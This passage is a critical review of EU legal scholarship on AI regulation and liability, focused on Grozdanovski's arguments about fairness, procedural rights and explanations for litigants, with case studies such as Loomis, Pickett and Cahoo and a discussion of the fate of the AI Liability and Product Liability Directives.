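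The comparison is good evidence that the Commission did not follow its respondents, but weaker evidence that it ignored the facts, because opinions from people who chose to respond do not measure risk either, as Grozdanovski and De Cooman partly acknowledge. The Commission also had an outside study and five closed expert workshops, which the slides list as "not made available". That is a fair complaint about transparency, but it also means outsiders could not tell how much these sources influenced the proposal. The same caution applies to the Liège consultations, which will also collect opinions.

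Grozdanovski and De Cooman also considered whether the Act could survive a challenge in court. EU measures must be proportionate, meaning they may not go further than their aims require. In *Monsanto*, a dispute over genetically modified maize, the Court of Justice required a risk assessment to be as complete as possible. Grozdanovski and De Cooman doubted that the Commission's evidence would pass that test, but thought the Court might accept the Act because it fitted existing law and fundamental values. Proportionality would then have two standards, one for physical risks and one less based on facts for risks to rights. They presented this as speculation. A successful challenge looks unlikely, since the Court leaves the legislature wide discretion in complex political and social choices.

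### Fairness without the word

One conclusion of the 2023 article was that the proposal protected fundamental rights without granting individuals any rights of their own. The final Act changed this by adding a right to an explanation in Article 86. But it still relies mainly on safety standards that companies must meet before anything goes wrong. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2025) argued in *Individual safeguards in the era of AI* that such standards are not enough. Their editorial introduced a special issue of *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, which included several contributions by speakers from the 2024 colloquium.

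They observed that the AI Act mentions fairness only in its preamble, which is not binding. The binding articles instead use related ideas, such as training data that is "sufficiently representative" and measures to detect and correct bias. The missing word proves little by itself, because a ban on biased data can protect people without mentioning fairness. The more important argument is that a company could follow every rule for a biometric identification system, and the system could still discriminate by ethnic background. The person affected would then need a right to use against the company, as well as a regulator who checks its paperwork.

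Grozdanovski and De Cooman divided the procedural rights into two groups. Informational rights, such as access to explanations and evidence, reduce the gap in knowledge between a person and the company. Remedial rights let that person go to an impartial court and answer the other side's case. Informational rights are of little use without remedial ones, since an explanation does not compensate anyone. Unlike safety standards, individual rights help only people who know or suspect that a system has treated them badly and are willing to act. Someone who never learns that software filtered out their application depends entirely on the standards. The editorial therefore asks for stronger rights in addition to standards.

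In 2025 Grozdanovski and Pieter Van Cleynenbreugel, a law professor at Liège, edited *The Standards of Fairness in Digital Law*, which extended the subject beyond AI. The book traces how fairness developed as a legal standard and entered five recent EU laws, on data, data governance, digital services, digital markets and AI. Grozdanovski wrote the opening chapter, on the philosophical foundations of fairness in these laws, and a chapter on AI liability.

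### Platforms and private power

The publication list at JUST-AI also includes a December 2025 review essay by Grozdanovski in the *European Constitutional Law Review*. It discusses *Digital Constitutionalism in Europe* by the legal scholar Giovanni De Gregorio, who argues that online platforms now exercise powers that constitutions traditionally gave to public authorities. Platforms write the rules on what users may say, decide whether a post breaks them and remove posts that do, often without any court or regulator. EU law has responded by extending data protection safeguards, such as duties to give reasons and ways to contest a decision, to online content.

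Grozdanovski's main claim is that De Gregorio was right to ask first how private companies came to hold the powers that create the risks of AI and digital technology. Most writers on the subject start from a list of risks and then look for rights to reduce them. Constitutional theorists have struggled to deal with private power because, even when they moved beyond the state to the EU, they kept assuming that public bodies make and enforce the rules.

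The essay is largely favourable, though Grozdanovski questions whether giving a human the last word leads to better decisions. He praises De Gregorio for looking beyond judicial protection, the subject of Grozdanovski's own projects. This wider view is useful because few people will go to court over a deleted post, and better access to evidence at trial would do little to help those who never sue.

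## The argument that litigants need to know how an AI system caused harm

Grozdanovski's fullest treatment of people who do go to court is the 2024 article *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*. Grozdanovski argues that someone harmed by an AI system needs to know how the system reached its output and why a person relied on that output, and that two directives the EU was then preparing would have provided neither explanation. The Commission has since withdrawn one directive and the EU has adopted the other, so several of the objections can now be compared with the final law.

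### Starting from what litigants ask

Grozdanovski started with what the parties in court cases wanted to know, whereas a study of liability would usually start with what the law requires a claimant to prove. Most of the cases are North American, because no court had yet applied either directive.

The standard is the party's procedural abilities, which Grozdanovski also used in the chapter on direct actions. The idea goes back to the "capabilities" approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who ask what people are really able to do with their lives. The legal scholar Abenaa Owusu-Bempah lists ten such abilities for a trial. One is deciding whether to plead guilty, so the list suits a criminal defendant better than someone claiming damages, and Grozdanovski adopts only the general idea.

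### Three American cases

*Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two of five charges after a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, and the sentencing court received his COMPAS scores. He argued that nobody could verify the scores without seeing how the program weighed each factor, which its developer treated as a trade secret. He also objected to its use of gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court consulted outside studies, which disagreed about the program's accuracy. It upheld the sentence because the judge had used the scores only as an aid and would have imposed the same sentence without them. Grozdanovski interprets Loomis as asking both for reasons to believe the scores and for the court's reasons for relying on them.

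In *Pickett* (2021), a murder case in New Jersey, the program TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett to a mixed DNA sample from a ski mask. His lawyers wanted independent experts to check whether the program applied its statistical method correctly. TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code, and by one estimate a full review would take eight and a half years. Grozdanovski presents the case as a shift from evidence about one result to evidence about the program's general reputation, such as validation studies and rulings from other courts.

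The prosecution did rely on that kind of evidence, but the appeal court did not think a good reputation could replace an independent examination. It ordered access to the source code and development records, under a protective order that kept the trade secret confidential by restricting who could see it. Grozdanovski's account leaves out this ruling, even though the ruling supports the argument.

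*Cahoo* concerned MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS flagged claims, sent out questionnaires, applied fixed if-then rules and issued notices demanding repayment, with penalties of two to four times the overpayment. The plaintiffs said that the rigid rules had produced false findings of fraud, that the agency was wrong to rely on them, and that poor notice had deprived them of the chance to appeal. The court held that the harm was "fairly traceable" to the contractors behind the system, without asking how MiDAS had reached any particular finding. Grozdanovski treats this as a way of allocating liability, but the test only decides whether a plaintiff has enough of a connection with the defendant to sue. *Cahoo* therefore offers little guidance on how to prove causation at trial, and MiDAS, with its simple rules, was far from a black box.

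A Canadian case supports Grozdanovski more than the article suggests. In *Ewert* (2018), an Indigenous prisoner challenged risk assessments that psychologists had developed mostly on non-Indigenous people. Grozdanovski reports that the prisoner failed to prove his claim. He lost his constitutional arguments, but the Supreme Court of Canada declared that the prison service had breached its statutory duty to take reasonable steps to ensure its information was accurate. That duty comes close to a duty to justify relying on a tool.

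### What the draft directives offered

The Commission proposed both directives in September 2022. The AI Liability Directive dealt with claims based on fault. A court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant had made a plausible case and had already tried to get the evidence directly. The court would presume that a defendant that disobeyed the order had breached its duty of care.

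Under another presumption, the court would accept that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output if this was reasonably likely and the claimant had proved that the output caused the harm. For providers of high-risk systems, the relevant fault was a breach of the AI Act's rules, such as those on training data, transparency or human oversight.

The Revised Product Liability Directive did not require fault. The claimant had to prove that the product was defective and had caused the damage, but the draft also provided for disclosure, and a court would presume a defect in any of these situations:

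- the defendant had failed to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court could also presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant showed that they were likely.

Grozdanovski objects that this evidence explains only whether the maker or user met standards set in advance. The article calls this an "ad hoc" explanation, though in ordinary English the term suggests nearly the opposite. Claimants also need a "post hoc" explanation of how the system produced the output that harmed them, since compliance alone does not rule out harm.

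The objection is stronger against the first draft than the second. Under the first, the AI Liability Directive, the central question for a high-risk system was whether someone had broken the AI Act. Under the second, it is whether the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A self-driving car that turns into a wall is defective however good its paperwork is, and evidence about why it turned is clearly relevant.

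Grozdanovski also found the AI Liability Directive incoherent. He argued that if a defendant withheld evidence, the court would presume fault, but the claimant, still without that evidence, would have to prove fault to benefit from the presumption of causation. This overstates the problem, because Article 4(1) accepted fault that a court had presumed. The contradiction came from Article 4(2), which required claimants against providers of high-risk systems to have "demonstrated" a breach, and the Commission could have fixed it with a few words.

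### The refused loan applicant

The article's main example is again the bank whose system favours mostly white neighbourhoods. A rejected applicant who suspects racial bias has to show that the system linked where applicants live to their ability to repay, and that this link affected the result. To explain the discrimination, she also has to find out whether the bias was already in the training data or the system learned it later. The answer may determine who should compensate her.

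Grozdanovski frames the applicant's case with the but-for test, under which the question is whether the harm would have happened without the supposed cause. Here, that means whether the bank would have approved the same people if its system had ignored where they lived. An expert could rerun her application with only the address changed. If the rejection became an approval, the address made the difference. The article also describes shuffling one variable across many cases and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. Neither test is conclusive, because her school or employer may reveal much the same thing as her address, but both can be done without reading the code.

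The draft AI Liability Directive would have led her to ask different questions. She could have used the presumption of causation against the bank by showing that it had ignored the instructions or fed the system irrelevant data, or against the developer by pointing to a breach of the AI Act. Grozdanovski replies that the link between address and creditworthiness caused her rejection, not untidy records. If the bank and developer had both followed the rules, the presumption would not have helped her. But the draft set only minimum rules, so she could still have tried to prove her case under national law. This weakens Grozdanovski's claim that the directives closed off any other route.

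The "refuge of ignorance" in the article's subtitle comes from the philosopher Spinoza. In his example, a stone falls from a roof and kills a passer-by. Told that the wind blew it down, believers ask why the wind blew and why the man was there, and keep asking until the only answer left is the will of God. Spinoza called that answer a refuge of ignorance because it ends the inquiry without explaining the fall. Grozdanovski thinks liability law's assumption that a human must be behind every harm has a similar effect. Once a court finds that somebody broke a rule, it can stop asking what the AI system did.

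The comparison is a little unfair to the law. Spinoza's believers thought they had found the cause, but a liability rule can require someone to pay without explaining the accident. Employers, for example, often pay for harm done by their employees even though the employers did nothing wrong. Grozdanovski's own 2022 proposal, that whoever accepted the risk should pay, also works without a full explanation.

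### The defendant's case

In 2021, Grozdanovski proposed a defence for employers that did not understand their own software. In the 2024 article, he turns that concern into a complaint about equality of arms. Both drafts let claimants ask for evidence but did not give defendants the same right, apparently on the assumption that a defendant already has everything it needs.

Grozdanovski also objects to treating a refusal to disclose as a sign of guilt, and compares it to presuming that someone who skips lunch has an eating disorder. The comparison is weak, because the presumption would arise only after a defendant had disobeyed a court order, and the defendant could still rebut it. A defendant who cannot explain a system is in a harder position, because the right to rebut is of little use without the means to do so. The draft product directive offered defences, such as that the defect probably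 arose after sale or that nobody could have discovered it with the knowledge then available. Grozdanovski suggests that to use them, defendants may need a right to ask for independent experts, who might have to reconstruct how the system reached its output.

### Winning a case and understanding it

The easiest reply to Grozdanovski is that presumptions exist to spare claimants this kind of technical proof. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a batch with an abnormal risk of failure could all count as defective, without proof that any particular one was faulty. Grozdanovski doubts that this reasoning carries over to AI, because a system that is unbiased in one setting may be biased in another. This is a good reason for caution with systems that keep learning. But copies of the same version of a program are, if anything, more alike than pacemakers,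 so a known fault in one copy is good evidence that the others have it too.

Grozdanovski's advice is to "presume less, prove more, and more effectively". This makes sense if people should learn from a trial what happened to them, and a party who loses because of a presumption also has an interest in the truth. But claimants who mainly want compensation could do worse under this approach, because they would have to pay experts and might still fail to prove their case. The cases in the article don't settle whether explanation or compensation matters more. Loomis wanted a new sentence and Pickett wanted to avoid a conviction, and both asked for explanations because they needed them to win.

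An explanation may also be impossible to get, as Grozdanovski accepts in a summary written for a talk. The article argues that the inquiry should then move from the machine to the person who used it. Expert opinion on a system's general performance can show whether a user had good reason to trust an output, even though it cannot show that the output was right. In *Coscia*, a case about a trading algorithm that placed phantom orders, testimony from the program's designer revealed what the trader had asked for. This is the most practical part of the argument, since people can usually give reasons for relying on a tool even when they cannot explain how it works.

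A more awkward problem is that a post hoc explanation can be wrong. Many methods build a simpler model that imitates the original, and Grozdanovski concedes that the imitation is not completely faithful. Grozdanovski also holds that an explanation is good in court if the audience has reason to believe it. A judge might therefore accept a clear and plausible account of something the system never did. If courts are to rely on these explanations, the opposing party needs a chance to test them on the same system.

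The article mostly just notes that, under both drafts, courts had to balance trade secrets against the need for evidence. It does not explain how courts should do this, though *Pickett* offers one model, and the question is now part of the ALPINE project.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Several involve prisons, criminal trials or public benefits, where the state owes people reasons that a private company may not. The parties also cared more about compliance than the article acknowledges. In an Arkansas case about an algorithm that cut home care for disabled people, the plaintiffs relied on the state's failure to follow administrative procedure law. Grozdanovski describes the trend as emerging and not yet consolidated, which is about as much as the cases can support. *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* are better evidence for Europe, because the claimants in those cases asked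 how a score was produced.

### What became of the two directives

The AI Liability Directive never became law. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page that tracks the proposal, work stopped until the EU adopted the AI Act, and the Commission sent a revised text in July 2024. That September, a study for the Parliament recommended replacing the proposal with a regulation on liability for software in general. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The Parliament's internal market committee also called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

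Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), by Cristina Frattone, argues that the proposal's withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses, because it would mainly have helped people get evidence. It also notes that a recital in the draft suggested the proposal did not cover harm from a human decision when the AI system had only given advice. This gap matters for Grozdanovski's cases, because a European version of *Loomis* might have fallen outside the proposal unless judges borrowed the reasoning of *SCHUFA* and looked at how heavily the decision-maker had relied on the advice.

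Grozdanovski (2025) returned to both directives in *Procedural fairness and AI liability*, a chapter in a book on fairness in digital law. The chapter's full title includes the label "BRIEF" for the directives, short for "Barely Reinforcing and Integrating Effective Fairness". The final manuscript dates from March 2025, a month after the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw one of the two directives.

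The EU adopted the Revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Article 9 helps claimants more than the draft did, because a court can order a party to present evidence in an accessible and understandable way. It still gives no express right to an explanation of a particular output. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal. This could include a car's logs, but the duty would not clearly oblige the manufacturer to run new tests.

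Article 10 keeps the presumptions. If proof is excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. Under the preamble, claimants need not explain an AI system's characteristics to establish that difficulty. This largely removes the need for a post hoc explanation to win the case, but Grozdanovski can still object that the claimant may be compensated without ever learning what happened.

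The complaint about defendants is now only partly right. Article 9 lets a defendant who shows a need for evidence obtain it from the claimant, which the draft did not. This would help a manufacturer that wants the logs from a customer's device. But someone else often has the missing information, such as the supplier of a car's driving software. The article gives defendants no right to get information from a supplier who is not a party, or to have an independent expert, so they depend on national law for both.

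Article 11 also covers software that changes after sale. A manufacturer normally escapes liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control, which includes being able to supply updates. The maker of a connected system therefore gains little by proving that a fault appeared later. Grozdanovski's worry still applies to systems the maker can no longer update, because the date of the fault still matters and may be hard to establish. It also applies to the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, which is likely to lead to the "battle of experts" that Grozdanovski predicts.

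None of this helps the refused loan applicant. As Verfassungsblog notes, the product directive does not cover purely financial loss, and a bank that only used the system would not normally be a defendant under it. Like the rejected job applicant, she would have to rely on discrimination law and her rights to information, and national law would mostly determine what she could make the bank disclose.
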